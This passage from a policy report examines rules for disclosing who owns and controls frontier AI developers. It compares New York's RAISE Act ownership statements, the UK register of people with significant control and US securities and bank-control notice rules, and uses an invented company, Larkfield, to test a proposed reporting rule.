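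The section also does not specify how many days a developer has to file after a material change. Other parts of the act set deadlines of 72 hours for a critical safety incident and 30 days for publishing a material change to a safety framework. The omission could mean that a developer has a reasonable time to update its list, or that it must update it immediately. The text gives some support to the stricter reading, since a developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a "current" statement on file.

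### The new office and the penalties

New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will enforce the ownership rule through a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Gilman had been head of compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and developers have until January 1 to register.

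DIGIT will have trouble checking the lists it receives. A Delaware charter does not name shareholders, and state officials have no general right to see merger filings. An employee who knew a list was wrong could tell the state attorney general, whose office has a whistleblower portal for technology workers. But Davis Polk notes that the RAISE Act lacks the whistleblower protections in California's law.

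If a developer fails to file or to correct false information, DIGIT can fine it $1,000 a day after giving notice and holding a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. Developers must also pay a share of the cost of running the act, and DIGIT can collect any amount they owe.

Under section 1427, the attorney general can seek larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, when a developer fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the act requires. Wiley reads this as covering the disclosure statement. That seems right, because filing a statement with an office means transmitting it, and the daily fines in section 1428 are in addition to other penalties. A developer could argue that the legislature chose the smaller daily fines specifically for ownership filings.

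State officials have said little about how they will use these powers. A spokesperson declined to tell Chip Dispatch's source how the state would act against companies that failed to register. On November 17 the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

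The act could also face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Hochul signed the first version of the act eight days later, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the act might become a target. In September 2026 a White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of state laws would undermine American innovation.

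The ownership list is a less obvious target for a legal challenge than the safety rules because it requires little work. If a court struck down another part of the act, the ownership rule could survive, since the act directs courts to leave the remaining provisions in force.

### The case for a short filing

A private developer could prepare most of the list from its cap table. The total cost should be small because New York covers far fewer companies than the Corporate Transparency Act did and requires only names, not the identity documents that the Act required. Tracing the investors behind special-purpose vehicles could take much longer, if the office requires it.

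A short filing contains no passport images, side letters or supply contracts, so a leak would do less damage than one from FinCEN's database or the FTC's files. It may also be easier to defend in court than the FTC's expanded merger form, which a judge struck down.

Names can still be useful because the list ties each one to a developer, which FinCEN's reports on SPVs did not do. An official in New York could start with the list and ask the developer's contact person about each holder's votes and contracts. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandatory transparency more broadly, as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

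The argument depends on officials asking those questions. They can see from the list whom to ask about, but nothing prompts them to ask again when control moves between people already on it.

### Do other states require ownership lists?

Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes New York's act as harmonising with California's AI safety law, which took effect in January 2026. Both require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but according to Davis Polk, California's law does not require a disclosure statement listing owners.

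Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. A brief news summary in Chip Dispatch describes its requirements as similar to California's, with independent safety audits added. The summary does not mention an ownership list, but that is weak evidence that the law does not require one.

California may have the most use for New York's information. Its attorney general receives notice of some changes at OpenAI but has no routine list of the company's shareholders. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The same platform might carry ownership lists. The RAISE Act expressly allows DIGIT to share incident reports and risk summaries with other authorities, but it has no matching provision for ownership statements.

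### Will the lists be public?

DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. A list of company names alone could satisfy that duty. But such a list would hardly need an exclusion for contact details, so the legislature may have expected DIGIT to publish more of each statement, including the owners.

Someone could also request an ownership statement under New York's Freedom of Information Law. The RAISE Act's exemptions from that law cover critical incident reports and assessments of risk from a developer's internal use of its models, but do not mention ownership statements. A court could infer that the legislature meant to leave those statements open to requests.

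A developer could still rely on the records law's general exceptions, which protect personal privacy and commercial information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury. A Delaware court rejected Iqbaljit Kahlon's similar argument for keeping the SpaceX funds' investors secret, but that ruling does not bind New York, and a developer might have better evidence of harm. Anthropic would find it hard to object to the release of Amazon's and Google's names, which it has already published, but a private developer might have promised its investors confidentiality.

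## The United Kingdom's public register of people with significant control

The United Kingdom has had a public register of the people who control its companies since 2016. Companies send the names to Companies House, the agency that registers British businesses. Unlike the US Corporate Transparency Act, the British rules have no exemption for companies with many staff and high sales, so a large private AI developer must file if it is a British company. Companies listed on the UK's main stock market are exempt. The rules do not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which are Delaware corporations, but they do apply to any British subsidiaries of either company.

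### The five conditions

Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a person with significant control is an individual who meets at least one of these conditions:

- They hold more than 25% of the shares.
- They hold more than 25% of the votes.
- They can appoint or remove directors who have a majority of the board's votes.
- They exercise significant influence or control over the company, or have the right to.
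- They exercise such influence, or have the right to, over a trust or firm that itself meets one of the other conditions.

The register shows which conditions a person meets. According to the government's *Summary guidance for companies* (2025), it also places holdings of shares and votes in one of three bands: over 25% and up to 50%, more than 50% but less than 75%, or 75% and above.

The third condition depends on directors' votes rather than the number of board seats. Under Mira Murati's reported terms at Thinking Machines Lab, one director can outvote all the others combined, so anyone with the power to remove that director would meet the condition.

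The fourth condition covers control that doesn't depend on shares. The government explained it in a January 2026 draft, *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026), and published the final version in March. According to the draft, a person has significant influence if they can ensure that a company generally does what they want. One example is a founder who has few shares left but whose voting advice the majority shareholders almost always follow. Another is someone who can veto the business plan without consulting anyone.

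Under the draft, a veto that protects a minority investor, such as one over changes to the company's constitution, usually doesn't count. Being a supplier, lender or director is not enough alone, although a director with unusual powers may qualify. Microsoft might not have met this test even if OpenAI had been British, because the UK's competition authority found that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy but not dictate it.

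In *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, Jofre and Knobel (2025) counted about 280,000 people who were linked to a single company or other entity only by "other influence or control". They suggest that some may be senior managers who did not need to register.

### What Larkfield would have to report

If Larkfield, the invented company, were British and all its shares had the same face value, the register would show the founder with 50–75% of the votes. It would also show whoever controls the investment fund, with 25–50% of the shares.

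| Change at Larkfield | Effect on control | What changes on the register |
|---|---|---|
| The founder sells one high-vote share | The founder falls from 52.6% of the votes to 49.7% | The founder drops to the 25–50% band |
| Larkfield buys back the employees' shares | The founder rises to 62.5% of the votes | Nothing for the founder, but the fund moves up a band for shares, and the manager of North, the SPV, probably appears |
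| Larkfield issues the founder a share with 200 votes | The founder rises to 76.9% of the votes | The founder moves to the top band |
| The founder gives the fund a proxy | The fund rises to 73.7% of the votes | The fund's controller replaces the founder as the main holder of votes, if only the fund can now cast them |
| The fund gets a veto over new borrowing | The fund can block decisions | Possibly an entry for significant influence |
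| North's backers replace its manager | The new manager casts 10.5% of the votes | Nothing, because North is below 25% |

Unlike the American filings, the register would show that the founder had lost a majority, but only because it records shares of the votes in bands and one band ends at 50%. An investor who went from 26% of the votes to 49% would stay in the same band and have nothing new to report.

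The 25% threshold can also keep a group off the register. As under the US law's ownership test, seven founders with equal shares would not appear. They would appear if they had a joint arrangement, which is an agreement to use substantially all their rights together in a way fixed in advance. The law would then treat each founder as holding all seven founders' shares and place each in the top band. Founders who usually agree but have made no such arrangement would not appear.

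A holding company makes the answer less certain. A person holds shares indirectly only if they have a majority stake in the entity that owns the shares, or if a chain of majority stakes connects them to that entity. A majority stake can mean holding most of the votes or having dominant influence. In an LLC with seven equal owners, no single member has a majority stake. The LLC's voting agreement might count as a joint arrangement, but a rule that any four members can decide does not obviously commit them to vote together.

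The British rules would reveal more about a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which New York's list would omit. If trustees jointly hold the right to appoint most of a board, each of them counts as holding that right. Anyone who directed the trustees could appear on the register under the fifth condition.

### Deadlines and identity checks

A company must take reasonable steps to identify its controllers. It must report a new controller or a change within 14 days of confirming the details, so a slow reply from a shareholder can delay the filing without making it late. If a company has filed no update for 12 months, it must confirm that its entry is still accurate.

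People who know that they control a company must identify themselves if the company has not contacted them, as the research group Tax Policy Associates explains in *50,000 UK companies are unlawfully hiding their true owners* (2025). Those who fail to do so can be fined or imprisoned for up to two years.

Since November 18, 2025, new directors and controllers have had to verify their identities. Existing ones had to do so at set points over the following year. For a controller who is not a director, the deadline falls in the first 14 days of their birth month, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Companies House reported in its *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) that it had issued 3.81 million personal codes to verified people by the end of March and expected to verify 6 million to 7 million people by November.

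The identity checks seem to have made companies review their entries. In the fortnight after the checks began, Companies House accepted 18,200 changes to controllers, 96% more than a year earlier. But an identity check establishes only that a person is who they claim to be, so an employee who agreed to stand in for the real owner could pass it.

### Freezing a shareholder's votes

British companies also have a way to make a silent shareholder answer. The procedure has three steps:

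1. The company sends a notice to anyone it knows or reasonably believes to be a controller, asking for information.
2. If the person does not answer in time, the company may send a warning.
3. If a month passes without an answer or a valid excuse, the company may issue a restrictions notice.

The notice freezes the person's shares or rights in the company. Under *Enforcement of disclosure requirements*, a schedule to the Companies Act, any transfer is void, nobody can exercise the votes, and the company stops paying dividends on the shares. Someone who knows about the freeze and votes anyway, even as a proxy, commits an offence. The company can ask a court to order a sale, with the proceeds going to the people who really own the shares.

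The company must tell Companies House within 14 days of issuing the notice. Officials therefore learn that a shareholder has refused to say who controls a stake, even if they don't learn that person's name.

A freeze costs the government little and puts pressure on the person who has the information. It can also shift control. Suppose Larkfield's founder has sold one high-vote share and holds 90 of the 181 votes. If the fund refuses to identify its controller and Larkfield freezes the fund's 40 votes, the founder regains a majority, with 63.8% of the remaining 141. A founder who runs the company therefore has a motive to find the fund's answers inadequate.

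The law provides some protection against this. A company must consider how a freeze would affect third parties, and a person with a grievance can ask a court to lift it. There is less protection against a company failing to impose a freeze when it should. The schedule gives the company the power to issue the notice, and a hidden controller who already directs the company is unlikely to let it freeze their own votes.

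### Stability AI's filings

Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, resigned as its chief executive and left the board in March 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. The developer was founded in London and is known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Filings for the British company, Stability AI Ltd, still listed Mostaque as owning at least 75% of the shares, so anyone who checked the register could have seen that he remained the majority owner. Mostaque also said publicly that those shares carried a majority of the votes and "full board control", according to Dataconomy (2024).

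On June 25, Stability AI (2024) announced new investors, including the venture capital firms Coatue and Greycroft. It appointed Prem Akkaraju as chief executive and Sean Parker as executive chairman. Munger, Tolles & Olson, the law firm representing both men, wrote that the deal "will result in new leadership and control".

The register named Mostaque for another four months. On October 29 the company reported that he had stopped being a controller the day before and that an American company, Stability AI, Inc, had become one, according to a filing list in Endole's *Stability Ai Ltd*. Bloomberg (2024) reported the change from the filings the same day.

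If the shares changed hands on October 28, the company filed very quickly. The filings are consistent with a deal that took effect in stages, which would also fit the lawyers' use of the future tense. They are also consistent with the investors having gained significant influence in June, through contracts and board seats, without anyone reporting it.

The one earlier clue is in Companies House's record *Abdo George KADIFA*, which shows that Kadifa, an American investor, joined the British company's board on June 11, two weeks before the announcement. Kadifa left in August.

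The October filings do not show how Mostaque gave up control. Selling his shares in the British company would have produced the same two entries as exchanging them for shares in the American parent. In an exchange, he might have kept a large economic interest.

The parent's shareholders are not on the register. CompTrack's *STABILITY AI LTD*, a copy of the entry from mid-2026, lists Stability AI, Inc with 75–100% of the shares and nobody above it. That August, Stability AI (2026) announced in a press release that it had raised $76 million from investors including Electronic Arts, Sony Music Group and Universal Music Group. An investor who owned 49% of the parent, and so nearly half the value of the British company, would not count as an indirect holder unless they also had enough power to dominate the parent.

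The entry for the parent may also be the wrong kind. Tax Policy Associates explains that a British company can generally list a foreign company as its controller only if that company is on a stock exchange, and Stability AI's parent appears to be private. Otherwise, the British company should name the individuals who control the foreign one, or declare that nobody qualifies. If no investor controls Stability AI, Inc, that declaration would be the correct entry, though readers would learn less from it than from the current one.

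### How accurate is the register?

Researchers have mostly looked for entries that are impossible or suspicious. Global Witness (2018), an anti-corruption group, found more than 335,000 companies that declared no controller, which is lawful if nobody meets any of the conditions for significant control. At least 10,000 others named a foreign company as their controller. In another analysis, it found 487 companies that appeared to control themselves through circular structures.

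In March 2025, Tax Policy Associates estimated that about 50,000 companies listed a foreign controller. It searched the register's data for foreign companies and removed those it could match to stock exchange lists. It believes that most of the rest are breaking the law, but it did not check them individually. An earlier version of the count was 65,000. The difference from Global Witness's figure may be due more to method than to a real increase. Tax Policy Associates also found that prosecutions for breaking the rules fell from 43 in 2016 to none in 2022.

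Jofre and Knobel analysed records for 6.1 million companies and other entities. About 20% listed no individual controller, and most of those had no ownership record at all. Some were probably exempt or had no qualifying owner, while others had failed to file, but the researchers could not distinguish these groups using the data. One entity listed 41 people with 25–50% of the votes each, a total of more than 1,025% that a simple automatic check would have caught.

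None of these methods can detect a plausible lie, because a false name with sensible percentages looks like a true one. The share of false entries is therefore unknown.

A 2023 law gave Companies House more power to query and reject filings. In the year to March 2026, Companies House used its new powers to address problems at about 158,000 companies. In a February 2026 survey, 86% of businesses agreed that the reforms would make its data easier to trust, but the survey did not measure whether the data was accurate.

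A member of the House of Lords asked the government how accurate the register had become. The government's answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Companies House* (2026), listed three measures: companies with up-to-date filings, verified identities, and corrections or removals. All three could improve even if companies kept naming the wrong controllers. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, is examining whether the reforms have made the register more reliable.

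## What a reporting rule would need to catch internal shifts in control

The UK register records some changes that no American filing would reveal. The table compares it with four American regimes, using six events at Larkfield, the invented company. Larkfield is a private American developer worth $10 billion and large enough for New York's rule to apply. The last column shows what would happen if it were British. Each event is separate and starts with the founder holding 10% of the value and 52.6% of the votes.

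| Event | Corporate Transparency Act as enacted | Merger notification | Foreign-investment review | New York's rule | UK register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider buys all the employees' shares in a tender offer | No | Yes, before the sale | Only if the buyer is foreign and gains control or certain rights | Yes, afterwards, with no set deadline | Yes, within 14 days |
| A newcomer buys a quarter of North, the SPV | Perhaps, within 30 days, but without Larkfield's name | No | Only if the buyer is foreign and gains certain rights | Unclear | No |
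| The founder gives the investment fund a proxy | No | No | Only if the fund is foreign | No | Yes, within 14 days |
| A side letter gives the fund a veto over new borrowing | No | No | Only if the fund is foreign and the veto amounts to control | No | Perhaps, within 14 days |
| Larkfield issues the founder a share with 200 votes | No | No | No | No | Yes, within 14 days |
| The founder sells one high-vote share, which becomes an ordinary one | No | No | Only if the buyer is foreign and gains certain rights | No | Yes, within 14 days |

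If everyone involved is American, no American authority would learn of the last four events. The merger agencies learn of large purchases, and New York learns of new names on a list, but control can change without a large purchase or a new name. Even when an investor is foreign, most filings with the review committee, CFIUS, are voluntary, so it might learn of a deal before it closes, years later or never.

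The Corporate Transparency Act would have revealed very little even before it was narrowed, because Larkfield was large enough to be exempt from reporting and North's report would not have mentioned Larkfield.

The British results depend partly on the numbers in the example. An outsider who bought 24 of the employees' 30 shares would stay below the 25% threshold and not appear. The 14 days run from when the company confirms the details, which can be long after the event.

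### Holder reports under section 13(d)

Section 13(d) of the US Securities Exchange Act already requires investors to report their own stakes when they beneficially own more than 5% of a registered class of voting shares. An investor who wants to influence control files a long public form, Schedule 13D. Passive investors and some institutions can file a shorter one, Schedule 13G.

The SEC (2023) cut the deadline for a first Schedule 13D from ten days to five business days and required amendments within two business days, effective February 2024. Since December 2024, investors have also had to file in a machine-readable format, which makes filings easier to compare.

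The eCFR's *Determination of beneficial owner* defines "beneficial owner" broadly, to include anyone who can vote or sell the shares, or direct someone else to, through "any contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship, or otherwise". The definition also includes anyone who can acquire such power within 60 days, for example by converting another security. Anyone who obtained the conversion right in order to influence control counts immediately.

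At Larkfield, this definition would cover the fund once it held the founder's proxy. It would also cover North's manager, who votes North's shares, but probably not Ana, who owns part of an SPV that invests in North, or Ben, who bought her future proceeds.

Investors in public companies can get exposure similar to Ben's through a cash-settled swap, in which a bank pays them any gain in a share's price and they cover any loss. In a separate opinion in *CSX Corp. v. Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP*, an appeals court judge argued that such a swap does not by itself make the investor a beneficial owner. The investor would become one if it and the bank had an understanding that covered how the bank would vote any shares it held as a hedge, or that the bank would later sell those shares to the investor.

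Schedule 13D also requires the investor to describe arrangements such as options, guarantees of profits and proxies, name the other parties, and attach copies of certain written agreements (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). Investors must report even if they pass 5% unintentionally. SEC staff considered a customer who ordered up to 4.9% of a company and whose broker bought more than 5% by mistake. The customer refused to pay for the excess but still had to file.

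Section 13(d) would be a good model for much of a rule on AI developers, although it does not cover private companies or non-voting shares.

### Advance notice under the Change in Bank Control Act

Under the Change in Bank Control Act, an investor must give regulators 60 days' written notice before acquiring control of a bank. The Federal Reserve, which applies the act to some banks and to the companies that own banks, can block an acquisition that is likely to do serious harm.

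Under the Federal Reserve's rule, in the eCFR's *Transactions requiring prior notice*, an investor acquires control of a bank by reaching 25% of any class of its voting shares. The rule also presumes control at 10% if the bank has registered shares or if nobody else will hold more of that class. The investor can try to rebut the presumption in writing or at an informal meeting, so the burden falls on the person who knows most about the arrangement.

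When a buyback raises an investor's percentage of the shares, the rule counts the increase as an acquisition, even though the investor bought nothing. If Larkfield were a bank and bought back all its employees' shares, North's portion of the Class A shares would rise from 22.2% to 33.3%. Under the rule, North would have acquired control and would have to notify the regulator unless an exemption applied.

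The bank rules also cover investors who cooperate. People can count as acting together without an express agreement, and the Federal Reserve presumes that close relatives, companies under common control and parties to a voting arrangement are doing so. A revocable proxy does not trigger that presumption, and a rule for AI developers should avoid this gap. The FDIC (2024), a separate bank regulator, has another useful presumption that treats buying options or convertible securities as buying voting shares, so an investor may have to give notice before it can cast any votes.

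OpenAI has already accepted a limited duty to give advance notice. Its Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. Under the memorandum with the attorney general, an incomplete notice does not count as filed, so the 21 days do not begin while a required document is missing. Delaware's attorney general also receives advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). These duties come from OpenAI's agreements with the two states and do not apply to other developers.

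### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent proposal, in Moini's *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, would bring large private developers into the ordinary public reporting system. Moini points out that section 12(g) depends on the number of holders of record, which is a poor measure of a company's importance. She would add triggers based on size, such as valuation or revenue. A developer could then have to publish its accounts, important contracts and governance arrangements without listing its shares. Its major shareholders could also come under section 13(d).

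Moini's view that this needs no new statute is doubtful, because the Exchange Act sets the holder thresholds and Congress itself raised them in 2012. The U.S. Senate's *Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act* (2022), a bill proposing a similar change, would have covered companies worth more than $700 million, not counting affiliates' shares, or with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least 5,000 employees, according to MFDF's *Senators Introduce Legislation Requiring Large Private Entities to Register with the SEC* (2022). The valuation test would probably have covered Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, when it was raising money at a reported $10 billion.

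Senators Rick Scott and John Fetterman introduced a narrower bill in December 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Disclosing Investments in Foreign Adversaries Act of 2025* (2025), which concerns money connected to "countries of concern". It would require companies making certain large private share sales to identify their beneficial owners, according to Congress.wiki's *Disclosing Investments in Foreign Adversaries Act of 2025*, which records no progress since the bill's introduction. The bill uses the section 13(d) definition of beneficial owner, so a company's report on a sale to an SPV might name the SPV's manager but miss foreign backers who only put in money. A proxy granted after the sale would not trigger a report.

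In November 2026 four senators proposed the AUDIT AI Act to address financial risk. The bill would require public companies to identify the entities and contracts through which they finance AI infrastructure, and the SEC might also require them to disclose ownership stakes, according to IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026). The public could learn more about how suppliers such as Microsoft and Amazon are tied to developers. But the bill would not require private developers to report, and it would not cover changes in their founders' voting power.

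*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting on decisions instead of shares. Each laboratory would name the person who can stop the training or release of a model. It would also publish when that power took effect, whether anyone had used or tested it, and how many decisions changed after a challenge.

Regulators cannot answer those questions from a list of shareholders, because the person with most of the votes may let someone else decide on releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a laboratory could start publishing the answers on its own with little competitive disadvantage, because it would be describing its governance and not its technology. They see publication as a first step, with contracts and laws to follow. But developers with an arrangement to hide are the least likely to publish voluntarily.

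### The parts of a workable rule

None of these proposals would cover all six events in the table. A rule that covered them all could combine the holder's duty to report under section 13(d), the advance notice required by bank law and the British power to suspend voting rights.

#### Which developers it would cover

New York's revenue test can miss a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has few customers. A reporting rule could keep New York's computing threshold and cover developers that meet it and have either $500 million in annual revenue or a valuation of at least $1 billion in their latest funding round.

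#### What would count as control

Votes are only one source of control. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board without appearing on New York's list, and a contractual veto appears in no American filing unless the investor is foreign. The rule would therefore apply to anyone who can do any of the following:

- cast or direct votes, including through a proxy or an SPV
- appoint or remove a director, or cast more than one vote as a director
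- block the annual budget, new borrowing, the choice of chief executive or the release of a model

The last item would cover a contract that delays a release, such as the parity clause FTC staff found. The list of vetoes needs to be short and specific, or companies would have to check every supply contract for signs of influence.

#### Thresholds for votes and value

A holder would file a first report when it reaches 5% of either the votes or the value. Value matters because non-voting shares, such as Google's in Anthropic, can gain votes when they change hands.

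The holder would report again whenever either percentage had moved by five points since the last report. New York's list and the British register can both miss a move of that size. Gaining or losing a majority would require a report even if the change were smaller. Larkfield's founder, for example, loses control in a drop of less than three points, from 52.6% to 49.7%.

#### Triggers and deadlines

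A closed list of triggers would tell people when they have to file:

1. A holding crosses a threshold for any reason, including a buyback, a new share issue or a conversion.
2. Someone grants, changes or ends a proxy or voting agreement covering at least 5% of the votes.
3. Someone gains or gives up one of the listed rights to choose directors or block decisions.
4. A new manager takes over a vehicle that holds at least 5% of the votes or value.

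The fourth trigger is for vehicles such as North, whose manager can change without any change to Larkfield's stock ledger.

Reports would be due within five business days, as for a first Schedule 13D. If a planned step would give someone a majority of the votes or of the board, the rule would instead require 21 days' advance notice. The 60 days' notice that bank regulators require makes sense for an authority that must decide whether to block a purchase, but an agency that could only ask questions or go to court would have less reason to delay a deal for that long.

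#### Who would report

The company would report its own actions, such as issuing shares, buying them back or signing a side letter. It could not report investors it did not know about. SpaceX, for example, did not always know who was investing through its intermediaries' funds.

Holders would therefore have their own duty to report. The manager of a vehicle would also have to name anyone whose share of it was worth 5% or more of the developer. A quarter of North is worth exactly 5% of Larkfield, so North's manager would have to name the new owner of that quarter. If that owner were another vehicle, its manager would have to check whether any of its backers reached 5% through it.

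#### Copies of contracts

Each report would include complete copies of the relevant side letters, proxies and voting agreements. A summary can leave out the important clause, and redactions can make a copy almost useless, as they did with some passages in the FTC staff's report.

A supply contract may run to hundreds of pages, so the parties could mark the clauses that give one of them a listed right. The agency would still need to be able to ask for the rest of the contract.

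#### Checks against the stock ledger

New York's officials will have few ways to check the lists they receive. Under a better rule, each developer would submit its stock ledger once a year, and the agency could demand an updated copy within five business days. Officials could then look for large registered holders that had never filed.

The comparison could also reveal buyers whose claims the company does not recognise. Axios warned that many people, and perhaps institutions, may wrongly think they own Anthropic shares. A May column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued that with better disclosure, investors would have known sooner that Anthropic did not recognise unapproved sales. A ledger check would mostly help buyers with stakes of 5% or more, because those with smaller stakes would not file.

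#### Loss of votes for failing to report

A fine of $1,000 a day is trivial for an investor with billions of dollars at stake, but losing votes is not. In Britain, the company decides whether to freeze the votes of a shareholder who doesn't answer its request for information, so a founder who runs the company can use this power against a rival. It would be safer to give the power to an agency, provided that it had to warn the shareholder and hear their case first.

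The rule should suspend only the rights that nobody reported. If the fund hid the fact that it held the founder's proxy, it could still cast its own 40 votes, but nobody could cast the founder's 100 until the fund or the founder disclosed the arrangement. An unreported veto would be unenforceable until it was disclosed, so suppliers that hold vetoes but own no shares would also have a reason to report them.

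#### Sharing among agencies

A single filing could serve several authorities. CFIUS could look for foreign investors that had never notified it, and California's attorney general could check whether a shift in control at OpenAI required notice. The law would have to expressly authorise agencies to share the filing, which New York's act does not do for ownership statements. Every agency that received a contract should have to keep it confidential.

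### A year at Larkfield

Suppose this rule applies to Larkfield and five events happen in the same year, each building on the last. Everyone involved is American.

| Month | Event | Effect | Would anyone report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The founder sells one high-vote share to a newcomer | The founder falls from 52.6% of the votes to 49.7% | Yes, the founder |
| April | A chipmaker buys all the employees' shares | The chipmaker gets 16.6% of the votes and 30% of the value | Yes, the chipmaker |
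| June | A side letter gives the chipmaker a veto over new borrowing | Nobody's percentage changes | Yes, Larkfield and the chipmaker |
| September | Ben buys Ana's stake in South, which owns a quarter of North | Ben has an indirect 1% of the value | No, because the stake is below 5% |
| November | North's manager privately promises to vote with the founder | The founder can rely on 60.8% of the votes | Probably not, although the rule requires it |

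Under current law, an authority would learn only about the April purchase, first from a merger filing and later from New York's list. Under the model rule, it would also learn about the founder's lost majority and the chipmaker's veto. An official could then see that the founder now needed others' support, and that a supplier had gained both votes and a say over borrowing.

Ben's purchase is too small to matter by itself. If he bought similar interests through other vehicles until his total reached 5%, he would have to report it himself, because he might be the only person who knew it. Larkfield's ledger would not name him, and each vehicle's manager would know only part of his stake, so an agency could easily miss him if he didn't report.

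The November promise is more serious. If all the other shareholders opposed the founder, North's 20 votes would decide the outcome. The promise counts as a voting agreement and gives the founder a majority, so the parties should have given 21 days' notice. But they wrote nothing down, and North's later votes could also be explained by its manager agreeing with the founder.

### Cost and the number of filings

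The Corporate Transparency Act was expensive mainly because it covered about 32 million companies. FinCEN expected initial reports under the act to cost $21.7 billion in the first year. If 20 AI developers each spent $1 million a year complying with the model rule, the total would be $20 million, less than a thousandth of that amount.

Investors would bear part of the cost. A vehicle's manager should already know its direct backers, but tracing a chain of vehicles could take time and legal advice. The 5% threshold limits that work, because a manager can stop once nobody further down could have a large enough stake.

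The same threshold keeps out most trivial filings. At most 20 holders can each have 5% of a company's value, and at most 20 can each have 5% of its votes. In OpenAI's October 2025 sale, someone who sold the maximum of $30 million gave up about 0.006% of the company. The whole $6.6 billion sale might have produced no report. That is acceptable if the buyers' stakes were small and carried no special rights. The rule would require a report once repeated purchases brought any buyer to 5%.

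### Investors' privacy

Congress.wiki lists the exposure of business secrets and personal information among the costs of the Scott and Fetterman bill, and warns that public reporting could deter some foreign investors. These concerns are stronger for contracts than for investors' names, because a side letter may contain prices or technical plans, while investors in public companies already have to disclose large voting stakes.

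A reasonable compromise would be to publish the names and percentages of holders with at least 5%, and keep the contracts confidential. Publishing the names would let outsiders look for mistakes, as Tax Policy Associates did with the British register. Home addresses and identity documents should stay private, and an investor facing a specific threat could ask the agency to withhold their name.

### Understandings that nobody writes down

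A rule limited to formal contracts would be easy to avoid. The model rule could borrow the SEC's wording for certain filings, which covers any understanding about a company's securities, "whether or not legally enforceable" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). It could also adopt the bank rules' presumptions that companies under common control, or relatives, are acting together unless they show otherwise.

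A reporting rule would not expose a promise between two unrelated people who both deny it. Evidence might come from an employee, a lawsuit or an internal message, though Kahlon's use of services that automatically deleted messages shows how easily evidence can disappear. The threat of losing votes gives the parties a reason to report the promise only if they think someone might find out.

Some influence involves no promise. Microsoft helped Sam Altman return to OpenAI in 2023, partly by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. A rule could have required OpenAI to disclose its contracts with Microsoft in advance, but not what Microsoft would do in a crisis.

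### Would stock market listings be enough?

SpaceX and Anthropic both went public in 2026, and OpenAI has filed confidentially with the SEC for an offering. Going public may not solve the problem. Renta, in *SpaceX Took Official Step To Go Public*, says it is better for large companies to list, but argues that companies have been stripping shareholders of their rights and that a listing brings less accountability than it once did.

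Going public brings much more disclosure, as Anthropic's filing showed, but a developer can train powerful models for years before it goes public, and it may never do so. Even after a listing, some changes could go unnoticed, such as purchases of large non-voting stakes or departures from Anthropic's Founder LLC.

### Legal challenges

The constitutional case for a federal law would be fairly strong because the Eleventh Circuit upheld the Corporate Transparency Act, although that decision does not bind courts elsewhere. A rule for a few large developers would have a clearer connection to interstate commerce than one for millions of small companies. Developers could still argue that requiring them to publish the information is compelled speech, but that argument would be weaker if the filing were confidential.

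A greater danger is that the law would leave too much to the agency. A judge struck down the FTC's expanded merger form because the agency had not shown that it needed the extra information, and the Treasury used its exemption power to excuse every American company from the Corporate Transparency Act. A statute could guard against both problems by stating that its purpose is to identify who controls AI developers, listing the required information, and letting the agency exempt individual companies but not whole classes.

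States would have trouble imposing the strongest penalty, suspending shareholders' votes. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to its internal affairs, including shareholder voting. New York could fine a Delaware corporation such as OpenAI, or bar it from operating a model in the state without a current filing, but suspending votes would probably require a law from Congress or Delaware. Delaware has little incentive to pass one, because companies that disliked it could incorporate elsewhere.
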